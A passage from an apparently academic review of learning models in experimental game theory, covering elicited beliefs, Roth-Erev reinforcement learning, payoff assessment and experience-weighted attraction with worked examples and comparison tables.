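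A player's own payoffs matter here because players no longer have to be indifferent between their actions. Suppose the row player's payoff at UL rises. If U's probability stayed the same, the column player, whose payoffs have not changed, would choose L as often as before. But U would then pay more than it did, so the row player would choose it more often, which is a contradiction. If U's probability fell, L would become more common, making U even more attractive. U's probability must therefore rise. With $\lambda = 1.5$, raising the payoff from 10 to 12 increases U's probability from 0.036 to 0.059. L's probability falls from 0.711 to 0.628, which offsets part of the increase.

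### Asking players what they believe

Everything so far assumes that players form beliefs by counting. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, tested this by asking them. New York University students played the following game for 60 rounds:

| | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| **Red** | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

In equilibrium both players choose Red 60% of the time. In the main experiment, 28 students played in fixed pairs, and before each choice they wrote down the probability that the opponent would choose each colour. A student earned $10(1 - (1-r)^2)$ cents, where $r$ was the probability they had given to the colour the opponent then chose. Under this rule, reporting honestly maximized a student's expected earnings.

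The stated beliefs were very different from running averages. They moved by an average of 0.28 from one round to the next, while fictitious-play beliefs soon barely move. The average distance between the two was about 0.25, compared with an average of 0.33 for two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, and it did not shrink over the 60 rounds. Another 28 students played with random matching, and their stated beliefs still moved by 0.22 per round, even though an average of past play should be more useful when each new opponent comes from the same group.

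Stated beliefs also predicted the players' own choices much better than fictitious play did. About 75% of choices were best responses to stated beliefs, compared with about 55% for both fictitious-play beliefs and the opponent's last action, and 50% expected by chance. With the logit rule, the average log-likelihood per choice was −0.615 for stated beliefs and −0.684 for fictitious play. Always predicting 50–50 would give −0.693, so fictitious play, which uses the opponent's entire record, predicted the next choice barely better than chance.

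Discounting older play did not make the counting rules predict choices well. With $\gamma$ estimated from the choices of all players together, the log-likelihood was −0.683. The estimates of $\gamma$ are also hard to trust because they varied with the method. The values that brought weighted beliefs closest to each player's stated beliefs clustered around 1, those estimated from each player's choices centred on 0, and the pooled estimate was 0.61. Nyarko and Schotter take this as a warning about inferring beliefs from choices. A value near 1 doesn't mean that people average past play, because if stated beliefs swing up and down, the closest weighted average may be a nearly flat line through the middle.

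*Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets* (Nyarko and Schotter, 2000), an earlier working paper on the same data, also scored predictions of the change from one round to the next. For players in fixed pairs, the mean squared error was 0.26 with stated beliefs and 0.51 with fictitious play. Experience-weighted attraction, a broader model that includes weighted beliefs as a special case, did little better than fictitious play, with an error of 0.48.

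The comparison is less fair than it looks. Players stated their beliefs moments before choosing, so the stated-belief model has fresh information about each round that no rule based on past play can have. Players may also have picked an action first and then reported a belief that justified it, a possibility that Nyarko and Schotter acknowledge. Stated beliefs were certainly not good forecasts of the opponent. They earned players $4.26 on average, when fictitious-play beliefs would have earned $4.43. Reporting 50–50 in every round would have earned $4.50. (Nyarko and Schotter show that stated beliefs come out ahead of fictitious play under a linear scoring rule, which punishes extreme forecasts less.)

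Stated beliefs also don't help predict the proportions of play in a new game unless someone can model how people form them. Although fictitious play was nearly useless for predicting a player's next choice in this game, the equilibrium it converges to was fairly close to the overall proportions. Across four versions of the experiment, row players chose Red 52% to 57% of the time and column players 54% to 66%, compared with the predicted 60%.

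### Does asking change how people play?

Asking players to state their beliefs may make them think about the opponent in a way they otherwise would not. Nyarko and Schotter checked this with 26 students who played in fixed pairs without reporting beliefs, and concluded that behaviour did not change significantly. However, choices matched the best response to fictitious-play beliefs 59% of the time when players were not asked for their beliefs and 55% when they were, a small but statistically significant difference. Their test of whether the logit model with weighted beliefs had the same coefficients in both groups also gave a p-value of 0.0145, which would usually count as evidence of a difference.

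Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, designed an experiment to detect such an effect. The row player earned $3.80 at the top left and 20 cents at the bottom right, and the column player earned 20 cents in the other two cells. Fixed pairs played 36 rounds. In 40 pairs, players reported no beliefs, and in 46 pairs they guessed the opponent's next action without payment. In another 46 pairs, they reported probabilities and earned money for accuracy, much as in Nyarko and Schotter's study.

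Paid reports changed how often row players chose Up in the first 12 rounds. This result alone is borderline, with p-values of 0.04 on one test and 0.055 on another, but the change in play between the first and last 12 rounds also differed, with a p-value of 0.027 on both tests. There was no detectable difference over the last 12 rounds, for column players, or between players who made unpaid guesses and players who weren't asked to guess.

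A logit model of belief learning suggests that row players who did not report beliefs initially behaved as if the column player would choose Left with probability 0.89, while column players chose Left 40% of the time in the first round. With paid reports, the implied belief was 0.45 and the actual share was 35%. Row players also responded more strongly to differences in expected payoffs when they reported beliefs. Rutström and Wilcox conjecture that the $3.80 payoff attracts people to Up automatically and that thinking about the opponent weakens the attraction. This would explain why column players, who had only 20 cents at stake, did not change their play. It would also explain why Nyarko and Schotter found so little effect from reporting beliefs, since neither player in their game has a payoff that stands out like this.

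If the conjecture is right, part of the own-payoff effect may come from players' unrealistic initial belief that the opponent will let them have the large prize, rather than from noisy responses to correct beliefs, as in a quantal response equilibrium.

Rutström and Wilcox also found that beliefs inferred from past play can predict choices at least as well as stated beliefs. Their best model mixes an ordinary weighted belief with a second belief that depends on the last round's outcome. To form the second belief, the player separately counts what the opponent did after each of the four possible outcomes, and so can notice some patterns that fictitious play misses. The second belief had a weight between 0.2 and 0.35, and estimates of $\gamma$ were between 0.90 and 0.95, which is much closer to fictitious play than to last-round best response.

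Among row players who gave paid reports, this model had an average log-likelihood of −20.5 over the 36 rounds, compared with −20.8 for ordinary weighted beliefs and −20.9 for stated beliefs. These differences are small, and the model predicted significantly better than stated beliefs in only some of the statistical tests. But stated beliefs did not have the large advantage that Nyarko and Schotter found, and in this game even a plain weighted average of past play predicted the next choice much better than a constant 50–50 prediction, which would give −25.0.

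## Reinforcement learning from one's own payoffs

In reinforcement learning, a player chooses an action more often the higher its past payoffs, without forming beliefs about the opponent. Even someone who has never seen the payoff table, or does not know there is an opponent, can therefore follow the rule.

Psychologists call this tendency the law of effect and trace it to Edward Thorndike's work in 1898. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller built it into a mathematical model in 1955. In their model, the size of each adjustment depends only on the current choice probabilities, so a reward in round 500 can move a player as much as the same reward in round 1. *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations* (Erev, Roth and colleagues, 2007) reports that larger data sets eventually contradicted the early learning models and that interest in them waned.

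Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, helped revive the idea among economists. They wanted a model that fitted a second pattern from psychology, that people learn quickly at first and then more slowly. Their rule had already appeared in biology, where Harley proposed it in 1981 as an approximation to evolution.

### The equations in the running example

Each action $j$ has an attraction $A_j$, which Roth and Erev call a propensity. If a player chooses action $k$ and earns $x$, then

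$$A_k(t+1) = A_k(t) + x - x_{\min},$$

and the attractions of all other actions stay the same. Here $x_{\min}$ is the lowest payoff the player could get in the game, and subtracting it prevents attractions from becoming negative. The probability of each action is its share of the total:

$$P_j(t) = \frac{A_j(t)}{\sum_i A_i(t)}.$$

In the one-parameter version all actions start with the same attraction. The only parameter is the sum of these starting values, the initial strength.

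Suppose both players in the running example start with 10 for each action, an initial strength of 20. The row player's lowest payoff is 0 and the column player's is 8. If the first four rounds happen to go once around the best-response cycle, the attractions change as follows:

| Round | Actions | Row's U and D afterwards | P(U) | Column's L and R afterwards | P(L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10, 10 | 0.50 | 10, 10 | 0.50 |
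| 1 | U, L | 20, 10 | 0.67 | 10, 10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | U, R | 20, 10 | 0.67 | 10, 20 | 0.33 |
| 3 | D, R | 20, 20 | 0.50 | 10, 20 | 0.33 |
| 4 | D, L | 20, 29 | 0.41 | 11, 20 | 0.35 |

In round 1 the column player earns 8, the worst possible payoff, so the player's choice probabilities don't change. Under this rule, an action becomes less likely only when the player tries another one and earns more than the minimum, so a bad result never makes the action that produced it less likely.

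Learning slows because the sum of the attractions, $S$, keeps growing. A reinforcement of $r$ raises the probability of the reinforced action from $p$ by $r(1-p)/(S+r)$. When $S$ is 20, a reinforcement of 10 raises a probability of one half by 0.167. After 200 rounds, the row player's $S$ is around 1,850, and the same reinforcement raises a probability of one half by less than 0.003.

Roth and Erev also considered two additions, forgetting and experimentation. Forgetting multiplies every attraction by $1-\varphi$ each round. Experimentation gives part of each reinforcement to actions the player did not choose. For games with two actions, Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999), in *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, give the chosen action a share $1-\varepsilon$ and the other a share $\varepsilon$. With $r = x - x_{\min}$, the three-parameter version is then

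$$A_k(t+1) = (1-\varphi)A_k(t) + (1-\varepsilon)r, \qquad A_j(t+1) = (1-\varphi)A_j(t) + \varepsilon r,$$

where $k$ is the chosen action and $j$ the other. Forgetting stops the total from growing without limit. With $\varphi = 0.001$, it levels off at about 1,000 times the average reinforcement, and from then on each new payoff has roughly the same influence. Experimentation keeps either action from disappearing. In the first round of the example, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ would raise the probability of U to 0.60 instead of 0.67.

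### A few hundred rounds and the very long run

In the basic model, an action's share of the total tends to grow when it has a higher average payoff than the other action. The Nash equilibrium is therefore the only rest point at which both players keep using both actions. But play may stay far from it throughout any experiment.

A rough calculation for the running example shows how slow the process can be. If each player again starts with a strength of 20 and every attraction grows by its average amount each round, U has a probability of about 3% and L about 32% at round 200. Over all 200 rounds, U averages about 8%, close to the 7.9% observed in Bonn, but L averages only about 26%, against an observed 69.0%. R earns 10 above the minimum whenever it meets U, which is common early on, while L never earns more than 1 above it. The column player then takes a long time to overcome the effect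 of those early rewards.

L reaches about 73% at round 1,000 and its equilibrium share of 91% around round 3,000, when U is down to about 1.2%. Even if the column player chose L in every later round, the row player would earn 10 from U and 9 from D, so the ratio of U's attraction to D's would grow only with the ninth root of the number of rounds. U would need more than 100 million times as many rounds to return to its equilibrium share of 9%. Chance would change these numbers, particularly in the early rounds, and a higher initial strength would slow the process further.

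Raising the row player's payoff at UL makes each occurrence of UL add more to U's attraction. A player's own payoffs can therefore affect play for hundreds of rounds, even though they don't affect the probabilities with which that player mixes at the rest point.

Experimentation changes the model's long-run prediction. If both actions start out equally likely and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, neither action's probability can fall below 0.2, so the model cannot reproduce the observed share of U. The rest point of the running example moves to about 25% for U and 26% for L.

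Roth and Erev argued that predictions for the intermediate term, when the learning curve begins to flatten, may matter more than long-run predictions. They based this on three two-stage games that people played ten times each. In two of them, a market game and a game about providing a public good, players moved quickly towards the equilibrium that theory predicts. In the third, one player proposed how to divide a sum and the other could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Play in this game stayed far from equilibrium. Versions of their reinforcement learning model with very different long-run predictions all reproduced this contrast, and their predictions for the division game began to diverge only after a very large number of simulated rounds.

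### Twelve games with mixed equilibria

Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, applied the rule to matrix games. They collected every experiment they could find with a unique mixed equilibrium and at least 100 rounds, and added one of their own. This gave them twelve games:

- Five 2×2 games used designs by Patrick Suppes and Richard Atkinson, in which the players' actions set each one's chance of winning. Twenty pairs played each of the four original games for 200 or 210 rounds, without money payoffs. Erev and Roth ran the fifth with ten pairs for 500 rounds and paid for wins.
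- Nine pairs played a 2×2 zero-sum game by Malcolm and Lieberman for 200 rounds.
- Twenty-five pairs played Barry O'Neill's 4×4 zero-sum game for 105 rounds.
- Ten pairs played each of two 5×5 games by Rapoport and Boebel for 120 rounds. These had the same pattern of wins and losses but different payoffs.
- The last three were Ochs's games. Their 56 to 64 rounds qualified because players decided each time how often to choose an action over the next ten plays.

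Erev and Roth divided each experiment into blocks of rounds, simulated the learning models and compared the simulated proportions of play with the observed ones. They first looked for the parameter values that best fitted all twelve games. Then, as an out-of-sample test, they predicted each game using parameters estimated from the other eleven.

Sarin and Vahid (1999), in a paper also called *Predicting How People Play Games*, reproduce the best-fit scores for each game. The table shows averages of those scores, which are mean squared errors multiplied by 100.

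| Model | Five Suppes–Atkinson games | Other seven games | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 7.02 | 1.12 | 3.57 |
| Reinforcement, one parameter | 0.29 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement, three parameters | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Fictitious play, four parameters | 0.23 | 1.06 | 0.71 |

Across all twelve games, even the one-parameter model has less than a third of the equilibrium prediction's error. Its error rises only from 1.00 to 1.02 when its parameter is estimated without data from the game being predicted, so its accuracy does not depend on fitting that game's data.

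The one-parameter model's overall advantage over equilibrium comes from the Suppes–Atkinson games, where the equilibrium predictions differ from the observed proportions by about 26 percentage points and the model's by about 5. In six of the other seven games, equilibrium is more accurate than the one-parameter model. It does best in O'Neill's game, with an error of 0.14 compared with 1.81 for reinforcement. The three-parameter model is still more accurate than equilibrium on average across these seven games, but by a much smaller margin.

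One of the Suppes–Atkinson designs shows how the equilibrium can predict play so badly. If the row player chooses A, the chance of winning is 0.3 against the column player's A and 0.8 against B. If the row player chooses B, the chances are 0.4 and 0.1. The column player wins otherwise. In equilibrium the row player chooses A 3/8 of the time. But if the column player starts by choosing each action half the time, the row player wins 55% of the time with A and only 25% with B, so a row player who learns from payoffs will first move towards A, away from the equilibrium. B becomes the better choice only once the column player chooses A more than 7/8 of the time.

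Erev, Roth and colleagues acknowledged in 2007 that the accuracy of the equilibrium predictions in the 1998 study depended on which experimenter had chosen the games. The games were not a random sample, so the averages are a poor guide to how accurate either approach would be in a new game.

### What counts as a reward

If people learn from payoffs minus the lowest payoff, adding the same amount to every payoff should not affect their learning. Bereby-Meyer and Erev tested this in 1998 by asking people to guess, 500 times, which of two events would occur, where one event had a probability of 70%. People who earned 4 points for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one chose the likelier event less often than people who earned 2 and lost 2, or earned 0 and lost 4.

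Erev and colleagues found a smaller effect when 28 pairs played 500 rounds of a game with the Suppes–Atkinson design described above. Players chose the action with the higher average payoff so far 63% of the time when a win paid 1 and a loss paid 0, and 68% of the time when a win paid 0.5 and a loss cost 0.5. However, moving the payoffs in the guessing task from −6 and −2 to 2 and 6 made no detectable difference.

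One explanation is that people judge a payoff against a reference point, which starts at zero and follows their recent payoffs, and that a payoff below it makes them less likely to repeat the action. To account for both results, Erev and colleagues let forgetting and the reference point adjust faster when recent rewards were large relative to their variability. They estimated this model on nine single-person guessing tasks and used it to predict the twelve games. Its error was 0.71, lower than the one-parameter model's error at its best fit. The model transferred well from individual decisions to games, although Erev and colleagues designed it knowing how the earlier versions had done on those games.

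### Payoff assessment

Sarin and Vahid proposed a model in which players also learn only from their own payoffs but never choose at random. A player has an assessment $u_j$ of what each action will pay and always chooses the action with the highest one. If action $k$ pays $x$, the player updates

$$u_k(t+1) = (1-\theta)u_k(t) + \theta x$$

and leaves the other assessments unchanged. The parameter $\theta$, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly assessments follow payoffs. Unlike an attraction in the basic Roth–Erev model, an assessment can fall, because it tracks an average and not a running total. The simulated players differ from each other because their first assessments are random draws between the lowest and highest payoffs in the game.

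On the same twelve games, payoff assessment fit best with a single $\theta$ of 0.01. Its error was 0.92, slightly below the 1.00 for one-parameter reinforcement. In the out-of-sample test the two models had nearly equal errors, at 1.01 and 1.02. The small advantage in fit comes from the Malcolm–Lieberman game, where payoff assessment has an error of 0.52 and reinforcement 2.27. Without that game, the average errors would be 0.95 for payoff assessment and 0.88 for reinforcement.

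Sarin and Vahid also compared the models' predictions with the distribution of choices across pairs in each round. In the 500-round game, a statistical test at the 5% level rejected payoff assessment in 42 rounds for row players and 48 for column players. It rejected reinforcement in 52 and 46, and the equilibrium in 153 and 219. In O'Neill's game the order was reversed. The test rejected the equilibrium in only 9 of 105 rounds for row players and 1 for column players, compared with 32 and 10 for payoff assessment.

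Letting $\theta$ differ between games cut the error to 0.43, but the best-fitting values then ranged from 0.004 to 0.979. At one extreme a player hardly reacts to a payoff, and at the other the latest payoff replaces almost everything learned before. The good overall fit is therefore weak evidence that people update assessments in this way with a stable $\theta$.

In this model, players can also get stuck on a worse action. Suppose a row player in the running example initially values U at 7 and D at 3, and the column player chooses L 69% of the time. U yields 6.9 on average, so with a small $\theta$ the player's assessment of U stays near 7. The player therefore never tries D and never learns that it always yields at least 9.

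### Foregone payoffs

Most people who had seen the payoff table would not make that mistake. They could work out the foregone payoff, which is what the action they did not choose would have paid. Pure reinforcement learning does not use this information. For example, a column player who chooses L against U earns 8 and can see that R would have paid 18. Yet in the first round of the worked example, the column player's probabilities did not change.

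Camerer and Ho, in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*, estimated how much weight people give to foregone payoffs relative to payoffs they receive. Pure reinforcement is the special case of their model in which this weight is zero. Across three sets of experimental data, the estimates were generally around 0.5, and tests generally rejected pure reinforcement.

Information that the rule ignores can also change how fast people learn. In one series of market-entry experiments, players with minimal information began to approach equilibrium only after close to 100 rounds, while players with full information reached an equilibrium relatively quickly. The difference came from seeing each opponent's individual choices, so the result shows that people use more than their own payoffs, but not that they use foregone payoffs in particular.

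Other evidence suggests that people often learn little from foregone payoffs even when they see them. In the experiments in *Recency, Records and Recaps*, counterfactual information did little to help people reach the best strategy, whereas showing them average payoffs brought them most of the way there. In guessing tasks run by Erev and colleagues, some participants saw which event had occurred, and so could tell what the other guess would have paid, while others saw only their own payoff. The two groups' results were very similar, but with only nine people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

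The value of information about foregone payoffs may depend on how long people play. In a later test on randomly drawn games, simple reinforcement rules predicted the first 100 rounds best, while a form of fictitious play that uses foregone payoffs did better in the last 100.

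## Experience-weighted attraction

Players who learn by reinforcement ignore foregone payoffs. Players who learn by forming beliefs think about the opponent rather than about which action has paid well, but Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho showed that belief learning is equivalent to a kind of reinforcement in which every action, chosen or not, gets credit for what it would have paid. Their model in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*, usually shortened to EWA, can give foregone payoffs any weight from zero to full credit.

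### The two equations

An EWA player has an attraction $A_j(t)$ for each action $j$ and a single experience weight $N(t)$, which measures how many rounds' worth of experience the attractions represent. After round $t$ the player updates both:

$$N(t) = \rho N(t-1) + 1,$$

$$A_j(t) = \frac{\varphi N(t-1)A_j(t-1) + w_j(t)\,\pi_j(t)}{N(t)}.$$

Here $\pi_j(t)$ is the payoff from action $j$ against the opponent's actual choice in round $t$. The weight $w_j(t)$ is 1 for the action the player chose and $\delta$ for every other action. The logit rule then turns the attractions into choice probabilities.

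The parameter $\delta$ is the weight on foregone payoffs. Camerer and colleagues suggest that people automatically reinforce whatever they did, and that $\delta$ measures a slower, more deliberate process of considering whether another action would have done better. The discount rate $\varphi$ reduces the influence of old attractions, either because people forget or because they discard old information on purpose when they think the opponent has changed.

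The second discount rate, $\rho$, controls whether attractions behave like averages or running totals. If an action pays $x$ in every round and the player always chooses it, its attraction approaches $x(1-\rho)/(1-\varphi)$. With $\varphi = 0.9$, this limit is $x$ if $\rho = 0.9$ and $10x$ if $\rho = 0$. Under the logit rule, making attractions ten times larger has the same effect as making $\lambda$ ten times larger, so a player with a low $\rho$ can lock in to one action. After many rounds $N$ levels off at $1/(1-\rho)$, and from then on $\rho$ and $\lambda$ affect choices only through the product $\lambda(1-\rho)$.

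$A_j(0)$ is how attractive action $j$ seems before the first round, and $N(0)$ is the number of rounds of experience that this initial attraction counts for. Camerer and colleagues found that $N(0)$ made little difference to the fit and later fixed it at 1. Like Roth and Erev, they subtract the player's lowest possible payoff from all payoffs. The zero point matters in EWA whenever $\delta$ is below 1, because adding a constant to every payoff would then change the chosen action's attraction more than the others'.

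### The older rules as special cases

When $\delta = 0$, $\rho = 0$ and $N(0) = 1$, $N$ stays at 1 and the model reduces to cumulative reinforcement, in which the chosen action's attraction becomes $\varphi A_j(t-1) + \pi_j(t)$ and every other attraction becomes $\varphi A_j(t-1)$. With $\varphi = 1$, the attractions are the same running totals as in Roth and Erev's basic model, although that model makes choice probabilities proportional to the totals instead of using the logit rule.

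When $\delta = 1$ and both discount rates are zero, $N$ is again 1 and $A_j(t) = \pi_j(t)$. Each action's attraction is then its payoff against the opponent's last action, and the player approaches myopic best response as $\lambda$ grows.

The less obvious case is $\delta = 1$ and $\rho = \varphi$, which gives weighted fictitious play. Let $b(t)$ be the player's belief after round $t$ that the opponent will choose L next, and let $x_t$ be 1 if the opponent chose L in round $t$ and 0 otherwise. A player who discounts old observations by $\varphi$ updates the belief to

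$$b(t) = \frac{\varphi N(t-1)b(t-1) + x_t}{N(t)}, \qquad N(t) = \varphi N(t-1) + 1.$$

The expected payoff of action $j$ under this belief is $E_j(t) = b(t)\pi_j(L) + (1-b(t))\pi_j(R)$, where $\pi_j(L)$ and $\pi_j(R)$ are its payoffs against L and R. The probability of R, $1-b(t)$, follows the same updating formula with $1-x_t$ in place of $x_t$. Substituting both gives

$$E_j(t) = \frac{\varphi N(t-1)E_j(t-1) + \pi_j(t)}{N(t)},$$

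because $x_t\pi_j(L) + (1-x_t)\pi_j(R)$ is simply what $j$ pays against the action the opponent took. This is the EWA equation with $\delta = 1$ and $\rho = \varphi$. If the initial attractions are the expected payoffs under some initial belief, attractions and expected payoffs therefore stay equal in every later round. With $N(0) = 0$ the belief is exactly the one that Cheung and Friedman fitted, with $\gamma = \varphi$. The same argument works for any number of actions.

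So someone who only keeps a discounted average of what each action would have earned, without ever thinking about the opponent's probabilities, makes the same choices as someone who forms beliefs. An observer can't tell the two apart from their choices alone.

### One round of the running example

Suppose the row player initially believes that the column player will choose L with probability 10/11. The row player is then indifferent between U and D, and both attractions are 100/11, or about 9.09. Let $N(0) = 1$ and $\varphi = \rho = 0.9$. The row player chooses U and the column player chooses R, so the row player earns 0 but would have earned 10 from D.

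The new experience weight is $0.9 + 1 = 1.9$. U's attraction falls to $(0.9 \times 9.09 + 0)/1.9 = 4.31$ whatever $\delta$ is. D's attraction is $(0.9 \times 9.09 + 10\delta)/1.9$, so it depends heavily on $\delta$:

| $\delta$ | Attraction of U | Attraction of D | P(U) next round, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.31 | 4.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 4.31 | 6.94 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 4.31 | 9.57 | 0.07 |

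With $\delta = 0$, the player is still indifferent after missing out on 10 points. D's attraction falls as much as U's because the model gives the unchosen action a payoff of zero. With $\delta = 1$, the attractions match the belief calculation. The player now assigns L a probability of $0.9 \times (10/11)/1.9 = 0.43$, so the expected payoff is 4.31 for U and 9.57 for D.

If $\rho = 0$ instead, $N$ stays at 1, and D leads by 5 points for $\delta = 0.5$ and by 10 for $\delta = 1$. The probability of U is then 0.08 and 0.007 respectively, so a single round makes a belief-like player nearly certain to choose D.

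In other rounds, an intermediate $\delta$ can make the player more likely to repeat the worse response, even though it looks like a compromise here. Suppose the same indifferent player had chosen D and met L, earning 9 when U would have paid 10. With $\delta = 1$ and $\rho$ back at 0.9, the probability of U rises to 0.57. With $\delta = 0.5$, the player credits D with 9 and U with 5, so the probability of U falls to 0.26. U would get more credit than D in this round only if $\delta$ were above 0.9.

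This affects the long-run mixture. If $\varphi$ and $\rho$ are equal and close to 1, each attraction is roughly the average credit that an action has received, and one can solve for the proportions at which play stops drifting. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, this rough calculation predicts 0.3% for U and 70% for L. The students in Bonn chose L 69.0% of the time, close to the prediction, but they chose U 7.9% of the time. The squared error is about 0.006, compared with 0.048 for the Nash equilibrium and 0.002 for stochastic fictitious play (the case $\delta = 1$) with $\lambda = 1.5$. Raising the payoff at UL from 10 to 12 increases the predicted share of U only from 0.3% to 0.6%. The model's row player settles on D, which pays about 9, and gives too little weight to the slightly better payoff from U.

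How typical this is depends on the game and the parameters. *Towards a taxonomy* (2021), a later version of Pangallo and colleagues' study of 2×2 games, analyzes the whole EWA family and finds that players' strategies may converge to a Nash equilibrium, converge elsewhere or never converge.

### Estimates from three kinds of game

Camerer and Ho fitted the model to three sets of experiments. In the first, pairs of players played constant-sum games with a mixed equilibrium. The second was a coordination game in which each player's payoff depended on the number they chose and on the group's median choice. The third was the "beauty contest", in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to a given fraction of the average wins. They estimated the parameters on part of the data and then predicted the rest.

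The estimates of $\delta$ were near 0.5 and those of $\varphi$ were between about 0.8 and 1. The estimates of $\rho$ ranged from 0 to $\varphi$, so attractions grew like totals in some games and behaved like averages in others. Statistical tests generally rejected both belief learning and reinforcement learning in favour of the full model.

An earlier working version of *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games* compares the two special cases, reinforcement and belief models. Reinforcement models often fitted the estimation data better but predicted the held-out data worse. Ranking the two by fit alone would therefore often have favored the worse predictor.

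Belief models did better than EWA in some of the constant-sum games, and this exception to EWA's success matters most for mixed strategies. EWA includes weighted fictitious play as a special case, so it can always fit the first part of the data, which is used for estimation, at least as well. If it predicts the rest of the data worse, its extra parameters have fit patterns in the first part that did not carry over.

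### The constant-sum games

The constant-sum data came from Mookherjee and Sopher (1997), *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games*. Master's students at the Delhi School of Economics played one of four games for 40 rounds against a fixed, anonymous opponent, with ten pairs in each game. Two games had four actions per player and two had six, and the winner of a round earned either 5 or 10 rupees. The stakes were high for students, who earned about 150 rupees on average when a month's room and board cost about 600.

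In the four-action game, both players should choose the first and third actions with probability 3/8 each and the second with probability 1/4. The six-action game splits the third action into three, each with probability 1/8. Mookherjee and Sopher deliberately gave both games a last action that is never better than a particular other action and is sometimes worse. A player who best-responds to beliefs has no reason to choose it, though they may do so by mistake, but a player who learns from received payoffs may try it, win and try it again.

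Overall proportions differed substantially from equilibrium, and doubling the prize did not materially change them. With one exception, the rule that best described changes in choices was one in which players favoured the actions with the higher average payoff so far. Best response to beliefs, whether based on all past rounds or only the last one, fitted less well. Early rounds seemed to influence play throughout, with no sign that players gave recent rounds more weight. The procedure may partly explain this. Experimenters collected and returned the choice sheets by hand, which took three to five minutes per round, and every player had a written record of all past rounds on the desk.

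Mookherjee and Sopher favoured reinforcement, but Camerer and Ho, using the same players' choices, found that belief models sometimes beat even EWA. The two studies specified the models differently, and the gap between fit and prediction in the working paper may explain part of the disagreement. Mookherjee and Sopher also found that their estimates varied considerably between games and between the early and late rounds of the same game.

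Later work by Camerer, Ho and their colleagues moved back towards reinforcement. When Camerer and colleagues surveyed behavioural game theory, researchers had estimated EWA on about 40 data sets. It often predicted more accurately than reinforcement or weighted fictitious play, except in games with mixed equilibria, where reinforcement did equally well. Estimates from those games tend to combine a low $\delta$ with attractions that behave like averages. In *Functional EWA*, Camerer, Ho and Chong similarly find, across ten games, that some version of EWA generally predicts best, but that one kind of reinforcement learning predicts well where the equilibrium is mixed.

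A low estimate of $\delta$ does not necessarily mean that people ignore foregone payoffs. Nathaniel Wilcox found that differences between players lower the estimate in this kind of game. *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009), a review of the theory, also cites Timothy Salmon's finding that experimental data have little power to tell learning models apart.

No learning rule stands out in these games partly because, when the opponent plays close to the equilibrium mixture, all the actions a player mixes over in equilibrium have about the same average payoff. Attractions then differ mainly by chance, whether they are based on received payoffs, foregone payoffs or beliefs, so the rules make similar predictions. In a coordination game or a beauty contest, by contrast, some actions soon become much better than others, and a rule that adjusts too slowly makes large errors.

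### Self-tuning EWA

Critics objected that EWA had too many parameters. A bigger problem for predicting play in a new game is that the estimates differ between games, so it is unclear which values to use. Ho, Camerer and Chong (2007) responded in *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games* by calculating the parameters from each player's experience. They set $N(0) = 1$ and $\rho = \varphi$, and replaced $\varphi$ and $\delta$ with functions whose values change from round to round, which leaves only $\lambda$ to be estimated.

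The change-detector function sets $\varphi$. It compares how often the opponent has chosen each action over the whole history, $h_k(t)$, with how often the opponent has chosen it recently, $r_k(t)$:

$$S(t) = \sum_k \big(h_k(t) - r_k(t)\big)^2, \qquad \varphi(t) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}S(t).$$

The surprise index $S$ is 0 when recent play matches the whole history, in which case the player keeps all past experience. It approaches 2 when an opponent who has made the same choice for a very long time makes a new one, and the player then discards almost all past experience.

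"Recently" means the last $W$ rounds, where $W$ is the number of actions that a player uses in equilibrium, which is 2 in the running example. Suppose the column player chooses L nine times and then R. L's share is 0.9 over the whole history and 0.5 over the last two rounds, so $S = 2 \times 0.4^2 = 0.32$ and $\varphi = 0.84$. If the column player chooses R again in round 11, L's recent share is zero and $\varphi$ drops to 0.33. With a window of one round, the first R would have cut $\varphi$ to 0.19. The longer window makes sense in a game with a mixed equilibrium because an occasional R doesn't suggest that the opponent has changed.

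The attention function sets $\delta$ to $1/W$ for an action that would have earned at least as much as the player did, and to zero for an action that would have earned less. A row player who chose D against L therefore credits U with half of its 10 points, as with a constant $\delta$ of 0.5. But a row player who chose U against L gives D no credit for its 9 points.

When a game has a pure-strategy equilibrium, $W$ is 1, and players give full weight to any foregone payoff that exceeds the payoff they received. There are fewer such payoffs as players settle on good responses, so the rule shifts from roughly weighted fictitious play to reinforcement based on averages. In a completely mixed game this shift is never complete, because in every cell one of the players has missed a better payoff.

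### Predicting the choices of new players

Camerer and colleagues tested an early form of the self-tuning model, with a somewhat different attention function, on seven kinds of game. They estimated each model on 70% of the players in a game and then predicted every choice of the remaining 30%. The table gives log-likelihoods for these new players, so values closer to zero mean better predictions.

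| Game | Self-tuning EWA | EWA | Weighted fictitious play | Reinforcement | Quantal response equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | −1,382 | −1,387 | −1,405 | −1,392 | −1,400 |
| Beauty contest | −2,119 | −2,042 | −2,051 | −2,504 | −2,497 |
| Median coordination | −104 | −83 | −95 | −105 | −285 |
| Coordination with two equilibria | −470 | −460 | −565 | −557 | −806 |
| Price matching | −445 | −443 | −465 | −561 | −720 |
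| Patent race | −1,897 | −1,878 | −2,279 | −1,864 | −2,914 |
| Market entry | −436 | −437 | −471 | −429 | −509 |

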